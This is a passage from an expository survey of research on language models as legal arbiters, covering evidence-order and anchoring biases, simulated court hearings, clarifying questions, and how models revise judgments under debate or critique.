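Evidence should carry the same weight wherever it appears in the file. Suppose the odds of guilt start at 1 to 1, the incriminating evidence multiplies them by 6, and the exonerating evidence divides them by 3. The odds end at 2 to 1 in either order. But the order often affects people's judgments. According to *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, most studies of evidence order find that people give more weight to what they hear last, though some find the reverse.

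*Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026), a study by psychologists at the University of Plymouth and three other institutions, tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on six simplified Polish criminal cases. Each case had an incriminating part and an exonerating part, and the researchers varied which came first. The model rated the defendant's guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). In half the conditions, it also gave an interim rating after the first part and could still see that rating when it gave the final one. Each model made 720 decisions with the basic prompt.

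The human baseline came from an earlier experiment with the same cases, in which Polish judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and laypeople gave 715 final ratings. The table shows the average final rating in each condition.

| | Incriminating first, one rating | Incriminating last, one rating | Incriminating first, interim rating | Incriminating last, interim rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.54 | 5.38 | 4.00 | 5.77 |
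| GPT-4o | 3.54 | 4.77 | 4.24 | 6.04 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.79 | 5.02 | 4.75 | 5.35 |

People and both models rated the defendant as more guilty when the incriminating evidence came last. With a single rating, the difference was 0.84 points for people, 1.23 for GPT-4o and 0.23 for GPT-5.2. These are raw averages, and the mix of cases differed slightly between conditions by chance, but the overall order effect remained significant for both models when adjusted for the case. It also persisted at a lower temperature.

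The interim rating made people give even more weight to the evidence that came last, so their final ratings fell when that evidence was exonerating and rose when it was incriminating. GPT-4o's ratings instead rose in both orders, by 0.70 and 1.27 points. GPT-5.2's rose by 0.33 when the incriminating evidence came last and hardly changed when the exonerating evidence did.

Bessis and colleagues suggest that a model may be anchoring on its own earlier answer. Anchoring would explain why GPT-4o's final rating rose when the incriminating evidence came first, since the interim rating was presumably high. It doesn't explain the larger rise when the exonerating evidence came first, because the interim rating should then have pulled the final one down. Whatever the cause, a court that has a model assess a file in stages should avoid asking it for a provisional view of guilt.

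The researchers tried three other prompts. One told the model that it was an impartial legal expert, another told it to reason carefully, and the third told it to be ready to justify its rating from the case. None removed the order effect. Telling GPT-4o to reason carefully reduced its order effect by 0.32 points, from an average of about 1.5. Telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating increased its order effect by 0.39 points, roughly doubling it.

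The models had to reply with only a number, so an arbiter that writes out its reasoning might do better. Reversing the evidence also changes how far each part is from the end of the prompt, and the experiment can't separate the effect of order from the effect of that distance. The models gave guilt ratings rather than verdicts. A criminal court that requires proof beyond reasonable doubt should acquit at both 3.5 and 4.8, so a shift of that size would change the verdict only in cases near the threshold.

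An operator can run each case with the evidence in both orders and send it to a human if the outcome changes. This is a more reliable safeguard than rewriting the prompt.

### Anchoring on a number

Anchoring is the tendency to shift an estimate towards a number one has just seen. It can affect judges, who often hear a number before they have to choose one. *The debiasing paradox* describes research in which experienced judges dismissed a prosecutor's sentencing recommendation as partisan, but their sentences still moved towards it. It also cites a review of 45 legal experiments, which found that relevant numbers shift decisions more than irrelevant ones.

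A dice roll can affect sentencing. In a 2006 experiment by Englich and colleagues, legal professionals tossed two dice before sentencing an offender. They imposed 5.28 months on average when the total was 3 and 7.81 months when it was 9. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) adapted this experiment for the decision model Jev. They put a line about the total of two dice before a shoplifting case and collected 500 responses for each total from 2 to 12.

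Dividing the change in the sentence by the change in the anchor gives an index of the anchor's influence, where 0 means no influence and 1 means the sentence moves as far as the anchor does. The professionals' sentences rose by 2.53 months for a 6-point change in the dice, an index of 0.42. Jev's rose by 0.30 months for the same change, an index of 0.05.

Jev's advantage is probably smaller than that. Jev assigned probabilities to sentences on a scale of 3 to 9 months, and the researchers took the weighted average. A model with no basis for choosing would spread its probability evenly and average 6 months whatever the dice showed. Jev's averages all lay between about 6.2 and 6.8 months, and its mean confidence never exceeded 18 percent. Its average sentences may have moved so little partly because it hardly favoured any option over the others.

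A prosecutor's demand should be harder to resist than a dice roll because it concerns the case. No study seems to have tested such a demand directly on a language model. The nearest evidence comes from models that grade texts. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that information about an earlier evaluation lowered the scores given by seven of eight models, by amounts ranging from negligible to fairly large. In a separate test of GPT-4.1 on 441 samples, a warning in the prompt brought the average loss of accuracy to zero, though the margin of error was about 5 percentage points either way.

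Anchoring may also depend on how sure the model is. Owusu and Feldman (2026) tested versions of Llama and Qwen in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*. According to the summary of their findings in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), confident models can resist an anchor even when they are wrong, while unsure models remain susceptible even when they are right. If that holds for legal decisions, sentencing is a risky task to give a model, because the law often allows a wide range of sentences and no single answer stands out.

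A tester could measure how much a prosecutor's demand affects a model's sentencing by giving the model the same closing speech twice, once demanding 12 months and once 36. Some difference between the two sentences would be defensible, since prosecutors know what courts usually impose and their demands partly reflect this. The tester should therefore also include a demand far outside normal practice. If the model's sentence still moved a long way towards that demand, the model would be treating a request as evidence.

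### When an irrelevant fact is relevant

All of these tests require someone to decide which facts are legally irrelevant. Remorse is poor evidence of whether a defendant committed a crime, but a court may treat it as a reason for a shorter sentence. A model that ignores remorse when deciding guilt and considers it when choosing the sentence is behaving correctly, and a test that mixed the two stages would score it incorrectly.

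*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) shows how hard it is to separate relevant from irrelevant facts. Twenty models played jurors in 500 invented American criminal cases, with and without a statement from the defendant. The statement left the severity of the verdict unchanged in 68 to 86 percent of decisions, but it made verdicts harsher on average for fifteen of the models. However, the statements combined remorse and appeals for sympathy with claims such as self-defence, which a juror is supposed to consider. Some of the changes may also be due to chance. GPT-5.5's verdicts became milder in 8.8 percent of decisions and harsher in 9.0 percent, much as one would expect from random variation.

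Hu and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by leaving out crimes for which an attribute is legally relevant. For example, they did not vary the defendant's occupation in bribery cases, because holding public office can be part of the offence. They also instructed the model to treat any sentencing factor missing from the file, such as remorse or surrender to the police, as absent. Otherwise, a model might have inferred more remorse in one defendant than in another.

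The rule can't block every inference. Two of the attributes that most often produced bias were the level of the court and whether the authorities had restricted the defendant's freedom before trial. Higher courts in China usually hear more serious cases, so a model could infer from a higher court that the crime was worse than the file suggests. That inference is reasonable for Chinese cases in general, but using it in sentencing is unfair because the file already describes the crime, so the defendant would be punished twice for its seriousness.

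In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) gave five models a discrimination claim against either an ordinary company or a prestigious one. The models awarded about 1.6 to 3.1 times as much against the prestigious company, compared with 3 times in a human benchmark. Liu treats the difference as bias, but a model might assume that the prestigious company paid higher salaries, so its employees would have lost more. The exact ratios are also uncertain, because Liu ran each prompt only ten times and the awards varied widely.

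A tester can check for such assumptions by stating the suspected fact in both versions. If the gap disappears when both versions say that the two companies' employees earn the same salary, the original decision depended on assumed salaries. In the card dispute, a model's ruling against the gambler may depend on a suspicion that she arranged the theft to pay her debts. The tester could check this by adding to both versions that the police have ruled out the cardholder's involvement. Even if the gap then closed, the original decision would be wrong, because a cardholder's job proves nothing about where she kept her PIN.

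Comparing how a model treats different people also can't reveal a fault that affects everyone equally. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, researchers had a ChatGPT model write more than 140,000 legal memos based on real police reports of common low-level offences. They expected to find racial bias, but the more basic problem was that the model favoured prosecution by default. Changing the suspect's race would not expose this tendency. Detecting it requires cases with a known answer, such as police reports in which the evidence is plainly too weak to support a charge.

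## Questions put to the parties during a hearing

Most of the experiments so far gave the model a case file and no way to add to it. At a hearing, an arbiter can ask the parties for information the file lacks. In the card dispute, the bank loses because nobody has shown where the PIN was. Before deciding, a careful arbiter would ask the bank whether it recorded the cardholder's call on Sunday morning, since she may have told the operator where she kept the PIN.

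That question would fill a gap in the record. Asking the cardholder how she remembers her PIN would test her denial. Asking the bank whether it accepts that a thief made the payment would narrow the issues, because if it does, the rest of the hearing need only concern the PIN. If a recording damages her case, the arbiter should ask her about it before relying on it, so that she can explain what she meant.

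### A simulated civil hearing

In *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had models play the judge, plaintiff and defendant in 100 real Chinese civil cases. In the main version, Kimi-K2.5 was the judge and the smaller Qwen3.5-27B played both parties.

The hearing starts with formalities, such as checking who the parties are and asking whether either objects to the judge. In the investigation stage, the plaintiff states the claims and the facts behind them, the defendant responds, and the judge lists the issues in dispute. The plaintiff then presents each piece of evidence and explains what it should prove, and the defendant can object to it. If an important fact is still unclear, the judge can question the parties further.

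Next, the parties debate liability, the law, the remedy and the meaning of the evidence. The judge can call for more debate on an unresolved point. After both sides make final statements, the judge writes the judgment and can search a library of more than 17,000 statutory provisions while doing so.

A model summarises the investigation and the debate as each ends, and later stages, including the judge's decision, use these summaries instead of the whole transcript. A summary can leave out a party's answer, in which case the judge decides without it.

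### Full hearing or direct judgment

Chen and colleagues compared this hearing with a direct judgment, in which the judge model wrote its decision from a statement of the facts alone. Kimi-K2.5 graded every judgment against the real court's on what appears to be a ten-point scale. The table shows how the average score changed from the direct judgment to the full hearing for three judge models.

| Measure (weight in total) | Kimi-K2.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GLM-5 |
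|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome (35%) | 5.31 → 5.25 | 4.86 → 5.15 | 5.15 → 5.46 |
| Who is liable, and for what share (20%) | 5.44 → 5.86 | 5.26 → 5.71 | 5.55 → 5.96 |
| Amounts (25%) | 4.45 → 4.47 | 3.77 → 4.21 | 4.15 → 4.45 |
| Legal basis (10%) | 5.54 → 5.60 | 5.12 → 5.25 | 5.34 → 5.59 |
| Multiple parties or orders (10%) | 4.98 → 5.05 | 4.78 → 5.06 | 4.94 → 5.34 |
| Total | 5.11 → 5.19 | 4.68 → 5.03 | 4.98 → 5.31 |

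The hearing helped all three judges allocate liability. It gave Kimi-K2.5 little other help, and that model's outcomes moved slightly further from the real ones.

The comparison can't show whether the judge's questions helped, because the hearing also added the parties' arguments, the evidence and the statute search, and no version left out only the questions. On a subset of 30 cases, removing the statute search alone lowered the score by 0.38 points, more than the whole hearing raised it for any judge. The judge also had the facts as the real court had established them, so it had little left to learn by asking questions. Withholding those facts lowered the score by 0.52 points, which suggests that the hearing couldn't make up for their absence.

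Chen and colleagues used the same 30 cases to change one condition at a time, with Kimi-K2.5 as the judge.

| Change to the hearing | Total score |
|---|---|
| Stronger plaintiff | 5.82 |
| No change | 5.47 |
| Emphasis on local regulations | 5.44 |
| Statute search limited to the Civil Code | 5.31 |
| Pressure from public opinion | 5.14 |
| No statute search | 5.09 |
| Different order of evidence | 5.09 |
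| Summaries by a small model, Qwen3-4B | 5.00 |
| No court-established facts | 4.95 |
| Stronger defendant | 4.91 |
| Highly empathetic judge | 4.91 |
| Pressure to close cases efficiently | 4.89 |
| Formalist judge | 4.84 |
| Impatient judge | 4.66 |
| Judge who puts substance before form | 4.57 |

The researchers report only averages, so the small differences may be due to chance. The choice of cases also affects the score: the unchanged hearing scored 5.47 on these 30 cases but 5.19 on all 100.

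Scores were 0.91 points higher with a stronger plaintiff than with a stronger defendant, a difference over ten times as large as Kimi-K2.5's gain from the hearing. Chen and colleagues suggest that a clear plaintiff makes the claims and remedies easier for the judge to follow. It may also be that the real courts mostly found for the plaintiffs, so anything that pushed the judge toward the plaintiff brought it closer to the real judgments. In either case, the judge's questions did not make up for unequal advocacy, although doing so is one of the main reasons for a judge to ask them.

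Telling the judge to be a formalist and telling it to put substance before form both lowered the score, so adding any instruction may have lowered it, regardless of the philosophy. The impatient judge did especially badly on amounts, where its score fell from 4.73 to 3.77. It may well have asked too few questions about figures, but nobody counted them.

### Improper questions from the lawyers

A judge also has to control the questions that others ask. In *Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) built SimCourt, a simulated criminal court that runs on the model DeepSeek-V3. They used it to simulate 20 real trials for which they had recordings. Three legal experts then compared the simulated and real transcripts of each trial without knowing which was which.

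| | Simulation better | No difference | Human better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: overall | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| Judge: clear structure of questioning | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Judge: impartial interventions in debate | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| Judge: control of improper cross-examination | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| Prosecutor: lawful questioning | 40% | 45% | 15% |

The simulation did worst on whether its questions were proper, but even there the experts preferred it more often than they preferred the real hearing. The experts read transcripts, which probably helped the simulation, because a model's polished prose reads better than the words of a lawyer thinking aloud.

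In one trial, for example, the simulated prosecutor asked whether the defendant had let three people use drugs in the defendant's bedroom on the night of 7 June 2022. This was a leading question, because it suggested its own answer, but the simulated judge did not step in. The human judge in the same case had a bailiff show the defendant the signed admission of guilt and asked whether the signature was genuine. The simulated judge asked only whether the defendant had signed voluntarily. The simulated judge also closed the evidence stage without ruling on the evidence, which the human judge had formally accepted.

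The simulated hearing did improve some decisions. Across 200 other criminal cases, SimCourt was right about whether to grant probation 73 percent of the time with the hearing and 50.5 percent without it. Prison terms fell within the correct statutory range in 88 percent of cases with the hearing and 87 percent without. Perhaps the hearing helped with probation because the defence lawyer raised an option that a model deciding alone could overlook.

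A model can follow court procedure well and still make poor judgments. In *Ready Jurist One* (Jia, Yue and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o played the judge in simulated Chinese civil trials and scored 87.0 out of 100 for completing the required steps, but 28.5 for its judgments. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 65.8 and 21.2 on the same measures. Both models are now old, but the gap is a good reason to score procedure and judgments separately.

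### Realism and variety

*AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, could question lawyers as US Supreme Court justices do, to help lawyers practise. For 62 cases argued in the first half of 2024, each model read the facts, the legal question and the argument so far, then wrote what a named justice would say next.

The researchers showed people pairs of possible remarks and asked which was more realistic. The best simulator had a win rate of 56 percent, compared with 41 percent for the justices' actual remarks. This doesn't mean the models are better questioners, because justices often make neutral remarks about procedure, whereas the researchers had told the models to probe the argument.

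In a harder test of realism, every simulator objected less than 40 percent of the time when the lawyer broke courtroom decorum, and less than 10 percent of the time when the lawyer gave up the client's case and argued for the other side. The second failure would matter a great deal in an arbiter, because a concession can end a dispute, and an arbiter who hears one should ask whether the lawyer means it.

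The researchers measured variety by sorting questions into types, such as clarification and criticism, and comparing the mix with that of the real justices. Let *P* be the real shares of each type, *Q* the simulated shares and *M* the average of the two. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*)

where each sum runs over the types. It is 0 when the two mixes are identical and 1 when they have no type in common. If half of a justice's questions sought clarification and half were criticism, a simulator that only criticised would score about 0.31.

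All the simulators concentrated on one or two types of remark, while the justices' remarks were more evenly spread. Matching the justices exactly would be a poor goal for an arbiter, since one of the types is humour. Coverage of the legal issues is a more useful measure. Five of the eight simulators touched on more than 60 percent of the issues raised in the real arguments, but the best one fully addressed only 41 percent. Each simulator had 27 attempts per opening statement, so a single round of questions would cover less.

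### Noticing that a decisive fact is missing

None of these studies shows whether a model can identify when it needs to ask a question. The best evidence comes from legal consultation, where a client describes a problem and an adviser predicts what a court would do. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LexPilot*, wrote two versions of a consultation for each of 432 Chinese civil judgments, one with all the facts and one without a decisive fact.

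Such omissions are common. In a preliminary study, students without legal training read about a case and then described it from memory. Their descriptions included 68 percent of the decisive details, compared with 87 percent for law students. When the researchers gave the incomplete descriptions to GPT-5.4, GLM-5 and Kimi-K2.5 without telling them to ask questions, only 4 to 7 percent of the responses mentioned that information was missing. In 34 to 41 percent, the models simply predicted the verdict.

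The models may have detected the gap and answered anyway. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models could recognise ambiguous questions when asked to judge them, but almost always answered such questions without seeking clarification.

In the main LexPilot experiment, ten models were therefore told to ask questions when they needed to, one at a time, and a simulated client replied. The table shows the results for three of them. The prediction scores measure agreement with the court, using a weighted kappa in which mistaking a successful claim for a dismissed one counts four times as much as an error of one step.

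| | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed that a fact was missing | 84% | 81% | 80% |
| Recognised a complete account | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Asked a useful question within two attempts | 74% | 73% | 69% |
| Prediction without asking | 0.431 | 0.428 | 0.357 |
| Prediction after the model's own questions | 0.518 | 0.479 | 0.428 |
| Prediction from the complete account | 0.646 | 0.623 | 0.592 |

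The models usually detected when a fact was missing, but they also requested more information in nearly two-fifths of the cases that were already complete. Asking questions improved the predictions of eight of the ten models. Claude Opus 5 gained 0.087, about 40 percent of the 0.215 it would have gained from having all the facts at the start. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 26 percent of its possible improvement, and Gemini 3.8 Flash gained 30 percent.

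The researchers then controlled whether the questions recovered the missing facts. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.557 when they did and 0.386 when they did not, which is lower than when it asked nothing. The other two models showed the same pattern. Irrelevant answers may distract a model, or the exchange may make the file look more complete than it is.

Even when the models recovered the missing facts, they performed worse than with the complete account. Facts scattered through a conversation may be harder to use than the same facts in one place. A tribunal could have the model restate the facts after questioning, and let the parties correct the statement before it decides.

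In a consultation, the adviser hears one side and can take the client's answers as true, but an arbiter may hear two incompatible answers to the same question. The LexPilot results are therefore better evidence of whether a model will look for a missing fact than of whether it will find the truth.

### Needed, used, improved

An observer should score three things separately: whether the question was needed, whether the arbiter used the answer, and whether the verdict improved.

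A question is needed if at least two answers that the party might plausibly give would lead to different correct verdicts. Missing information alone does not make a question necessary. In an example from *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 did not know which of two options a person preferred, so it asked, but a third option was the right choice whatever the answer. This test is a little too strict for hearings, where an arbiter sometimes asks a question mainly to give a party the chance to respond.

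The observer can test counterfactually whether the arbiter used a party's answer by replacing the answer with a different one and rerunning the rest of the case. To measure whether the question improves the verdict, the observer must know which verdict is correct on the full facts and compare how often the arbiter reaches it with and without the question.

Suppose the arbiter in the card dispute asks the bank whether it recorded the Sunday call. The bank produces a recording in which the cardholder says her PIN was on a slip of paper next to the card. The arbiter asks her whether this is true, and she confirms it. Under clause 9 the bank should now win. But the arbiter orders a refund, writing that "the bank has offered no evidence of where the PIN was".

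The question was needed because the cardholder should win if there is no recording but lose given this one. To see whether the arbiter used the answer, the observer runs the case 20 times with the recording and 20 times with the bank replying that it didn't record the call. The arbiter orders a refund in 18 runs with the recording and 19 without it, so the answer makes almost no difference. When the observer leaves the question out, the arbiter orders a refund in all 20 runs. When the recording exists, asking for it therefore raises the share of correct verdicts only from 0 to 10 percent.

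To help find the cause, the observer can also run the case with the recording in the original file and ask no questions. If the arbiter now finds for the bank in 19 of 20 runs, it can apply clause 9 and must be losing the answer between the hearing and the judgment. In a system like the simulated civil court, the summaries are the obvious place to look.

Someone grading only the transcript would rate this arbiter highly. The people involved may also trust it too much. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment. When the assistant asked two questions first, people spent less time checking its recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including ones that broke a stated requirement. A party who has just lost has a strong reason to check the decision, but a human arbitrator reviewing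 a model's draft might well make the same mistake.

The three scores can also differ for other reasons. If the cardholder lies, the arbiter may ask a necessary question, use her answer and reach the wrong verdict because of it. More thorough questioning doesn't always lead to better final answers either. In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) trained one small model to ask for missing information and another to correct users' false claims, then tested both on medical, mathematical and other problems with important details removed. Of the cases it answered, the model trained to correct false claims first resolved every missing point in 81 percent, compared with 68 percent for the model trained to ask, but both were right about 62 percent of the time. The more thorough model also asked a needless question in 14 percent of cases, compared with 3 percent for the other. *Asking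 What Matters* (2026) similarly found that in software tasks, longer lists of questions did not consistently improve results, and the user could answer a smaller share of the questions in them.

### Parties who answer too readily

Models that play the parties may be more forthcoming than real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people giving tasks to an AI agent. The simulated users were too cooperative, which made the agents look more successful than they were with people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users on shopping tasks made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones.

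The simulated client in LexPilot had instructions to answer accurately, and it gave a correct and sufficient answer to 94 percent of direct test questions. LexPilot also tested less helpful clients. When the client was vague at first and gave the fact only if asked again, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.518 to 0.478. When the client gave an incomplete or mistaken answer and corrected it in the next reply, the score fell to 0.450, not far above the 0.431 the model scored without asking any questions.

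Those clients still wanted good advice and eventually told the truth, but a party to a dispute may gain by never telling it. In the card dispute, a real cardholder who heard the recording might say she had been upset and had misspoken. The arbiter would then have to weigh her two conflicting statements.

Tests of a model arbiter should therefore include parties with something to hide, preferably some of them human. The tester could instruct the model playing the cardholder to mention the slip of paper only if the arbiter asks about it directly, and to answer vaguely the first time. The tester can then count how often the arbiter asks again.

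## Responses to feedback, counter-argument and pressure

Parties at a hearing answer questions, but they also try to change the arbiter's mind. In the card dispute, an arbiter might at first favour the bank because nobody knows where the cardholder kept her PIN. If the cardholder then points out that clause 9 requires the bank to prove where she kept it, the arbiter should change its view. Another arbiter might rightly favour a refund, and it should keep that view if the bank insists, without new evidence or argument, that customers always have to prove their case.

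### Two rates of change

The wrong-to-right rate is the share of wrong first answers that an arbiter corrects after hearing an argument. The right-to-wrong rate is the share of right first answers that it abandons. If an arbiter starts with accuracy *a*, corrects wrong answers at rate *c* and abandons right ones at rate *r*, its accuracy afterwards is

*a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Suppose a model decides 100 cases and gets 80 right. After hearing objections, it corrects 8 of the 20 wrong decisions (40 percent) and reverses 8 of the 80 right ones (10 percent). Its accuracy is still 80 percent, but 16 cases now have a different winner.

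The more accurate an arbiter is, the fewer right answers it can abandon when challenged without lowering its overall accuracy. If challenges lead it to correct 40 percent of its errors, an arbiter that starts at 80 percent accuracy breaks even when it abandons 10 percent of its right answers, while one that starts at 95 percent breaks even at only about 2 percent.

As in the paraphrase test, only changes beyond those on a plain rerun count as a response to the argument.

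### People and models reading the same debates

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, counted changes of judgment in both directions. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about science and technology, one true and one false in each pair. In one pair, the true statement was that the US government banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it paid for exploratory research and then lost interest. No outside expert checked the statements.

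Each judge chose a statement, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read a debate and chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each defending an assigned statement in three turns of up to 100 words. The human judges were native English speakers from an online recruitment service, and about half began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. The model judges judged each debate twice, once with each debater speaking first.

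Carro and colleagues report changes as shares of all judgments. Dividing by the number of answers that were right at first, and separately by the number that were wrong at first, gives the two rates.

| Judge | Right-to-wrong | Wrong-to-right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4 of 38 (10.5%) | 19 of 54 (35.2%) | 41.3% → 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17 of 162 (10.5%) | 5 of 28 (17.9%) | 85.3% → 78.9% |
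| GPT-4o | 11 of 171 (6.4%) | 8 of 27 (29.6%) | 86.4% → 84.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 of 180 (6.1%) | 10 of 16 (62.5%) | 91.8% → 91.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 of 168 (1.2%) | 13 of 30 (43.3%) | 84.8% → 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 of 184 (0%) | 6 of 14 (42.9%) | 92.9% → 96.0% |

The debate significantly improved people's accuracy. Tossing a coin for the second answer would also have raised accuracy, to about 50 percent, but it would have made half of the right answers wrong instead of a tenth. Another 232 people read debates before discussing them in groups. Including them raises the share of right answers that became wrong to 16 percent and leaves the share of wrong answers that became right at 35 percent, so the main result holds in the larger sample.

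Sonnet 4 abandoned right answers at the same rate as the people in the table. Its accuracy fell because it started with many more right answers and corrected fewer of its wrong ones. Even if it had corrected wrong answers at the same rate as the people, its accuracy would have dropped to 81.5 percent. Much of the contrast in the paper's title therefore comes from the difference in initial accuracy.

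GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash did better than people on both rates, though only GPT-5.2's gain in accuracy was statistically significant. Both models had probably learned many of the answers in training, which makes a right answer easier to defend. The two rates nearly cancelled out for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which changed 21 of its 196 answers and ended with one fewer right answer.

Three small open models did much worse. Gemma 3 4B's accuracy fell from 72 to 48 percent, mainly because it favored whoever spoke first. It was right 68 percent of the time when the speaker defending the truth went first and 27 percent when that speaker went second. Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar gap, but Sonnet 4 did not. A claimant usually speaks first at a hearing, so a model with this bias would give claimants an unearned advantage.

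People's average confidence rose from 58 to 68 after the debate. Sonnet 4's confidence fell by 1.4 to 6.5 points in every version of the experiment, even in versions where its accuracy rose. The confidence of the other four large models hardly changed unless the researchers had assigned them a belief.

A decision-maker can reasonably become less confident after hearing a good opposing argument. But a court needs confidence to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so that it can send doubtful cases to someone else. People's confidence met this need to some extent. Those who rated their confidence at 75 or above after a debate were right 74 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for everyone.

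### Debate with a belief already in the prompt

In another version, Carro and colleagues used the system prompt to give each model a general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. The belief was true in half of the judgments and false in the rest.

Sonnet 4's overall accuracy barely changed after debate, from 52.3 to 50.8 percent, because it rose when the prompt had given the model a true belief and fell when the belief was false. With a true belief, Sonnet 4 corrected 12 of its 17 wrong answers and abandoned only 8 of 181 right ones. With a false belief, it corrected 13 of 172 wrong answers and abandoned 23 of 26 right ones. Debate thus moved it towards the belief it had been given. The two debaters had argued for opposite sides, and Sonnet 4 apparently used the arguments that suited that belief.

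Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, correcting 40 of the 191 wrong answers it gave under a false belief, but it still got about four in five of them wrong.

The prompt instructed the models to answer from the assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons, so they may have kept their views partly because they were following instructions. The cause makes little difference to a party to a dispute. If an operator tells the arbiter in its prompt that most customers who report stolen cards have been careless, the cardholder may be unable to argue it out of that view. The confidence ratings wouldn't help anyone detect the problem either. In the experiments with panels, agreeing with the assigned belief added about 10 points to a model's confidence, while being right added only 3.5.

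Pressure can come from other panel members as well as parties. On three-member panels of Sonnet 4, a member in the minority changed its answer 25 percent of the time, and 54 percent when the panel had to reach consensus.

### A critic who is free to agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports a more favourable result from 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One model, the proposer, wrote an answer and defended it. A second copy of that model, the critic, argued either that the answer was right or that it was wrong. A weaker model then judged the answer. In the comparison version, the judge heard only the proposer.

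The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which penalizes a judge that approves every answer. For each verdict, "correct" and "incorrect", let *P* be the share of those verdicts that are right and *R* the share of answers deserving that verdict that receive it. The F1 score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), and macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. If 74 percent of the answers are correct, a judge that approves them all has an accuracy of 74 percent but a macro-F1 of about 0.43.

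Adding the critic raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points for three of the five combinations of proposer and judge and made no significant difference for the other two. In the three that improved, most of the benefit came from judges approving wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often than when they heard the proposer alone.

The gain depended heavily on what the judge could do without help. Elasky and colleagues used a larger judge, a simpler prompt or both to re-judge the programming debates in which Qwen3.5-122B was both proposer and critic.

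| Judge | Prompt | Proposer alone | With critic | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 points (not significant) |

With a simpler prompt, the gain from adding a critic shrank because judges became better at assessing a proposer alone, while their scores with a critic hardly changed. The original prompt had told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and work through an example itself, and the smaller judge did better without those instructions. About half of the original 14-point gain therefore came from a prompt that lowered the scores without a critic. Nobody reran the logic puzzles with the simpler prompt, so the gains there may be inflated too.

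Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps when it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. Their review of the transcripts supports this. In the successful combinations, the judges did their own checking in at least 78 percent of the correct verdicts reviewed. The judge gpt-oss-20B did so in 67 to 82 percent of them without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one, when it started summarising the argument instead of testing it. Because the evidence comes from only five combinations, the two conditions are a plausible explanation, not an established rule.

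Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. In 94 to 99 percent of cases, judges who saw only the critic's opening statement gave the same verdict as those who saw the full exchange. A party's right to answer an accusation doesn't depend on whether the answer usually changes the result, so this finding alone doesn't justify stopping after one reply to save money.

### Why the two studies disagree

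The critic's freedom to agree is probably the most important difference. Because the critic gave its own opinion, a judge could do well just by adopting it, and in the three successful combinations the judges scored within 3 points of the critic. In Carro and colleagues' debates, one debater always had to defend the false statement, so a judge had no opinion to copy and had to work out which argument was better. Court hearings are much more like these debates, because the bank's lawyer will argue for the bank whether or not the bank is right.

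The tasks also differ in how much a judge can check. A judge can test a criticism of a computer program by working through an example, but it can't confirm what US aviation policy was in the 1970s from two debaters' assertions. Legal disputes contain both kinds of claim, since an arbiter can look up what clause 9 requires but not where the cardholder kept her PIN.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information it lacks. Their models already knew most of the answers, whereas the people were often guessing. More tentatively, they suggest that the gap in ability between judge and debaters also matters. Sonnet 4 may be too close in ability to Opus 4.5 to gain much, and the small open models may be too weak to follow the arguments. The shrinking gains in the programming experiment fit the explanation for Sonnet 4, since the judge that matched the critic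 in size gained least. Neither study establishes that the gap matters, because Carro and colleagues did not vary it while holding everything else fixed.

Part of the disagreement comes from what each study compares. Carro and colleagues compare a judge's answers before and after a debate, while Elasky and colleagues compare judges who heard both a proposer and a critic with judges who heard only the proposer. On the second comparison, Sonnet 4 ended at 78.9 percent with the critic and 76.6 percent without, a difference that was not significant.

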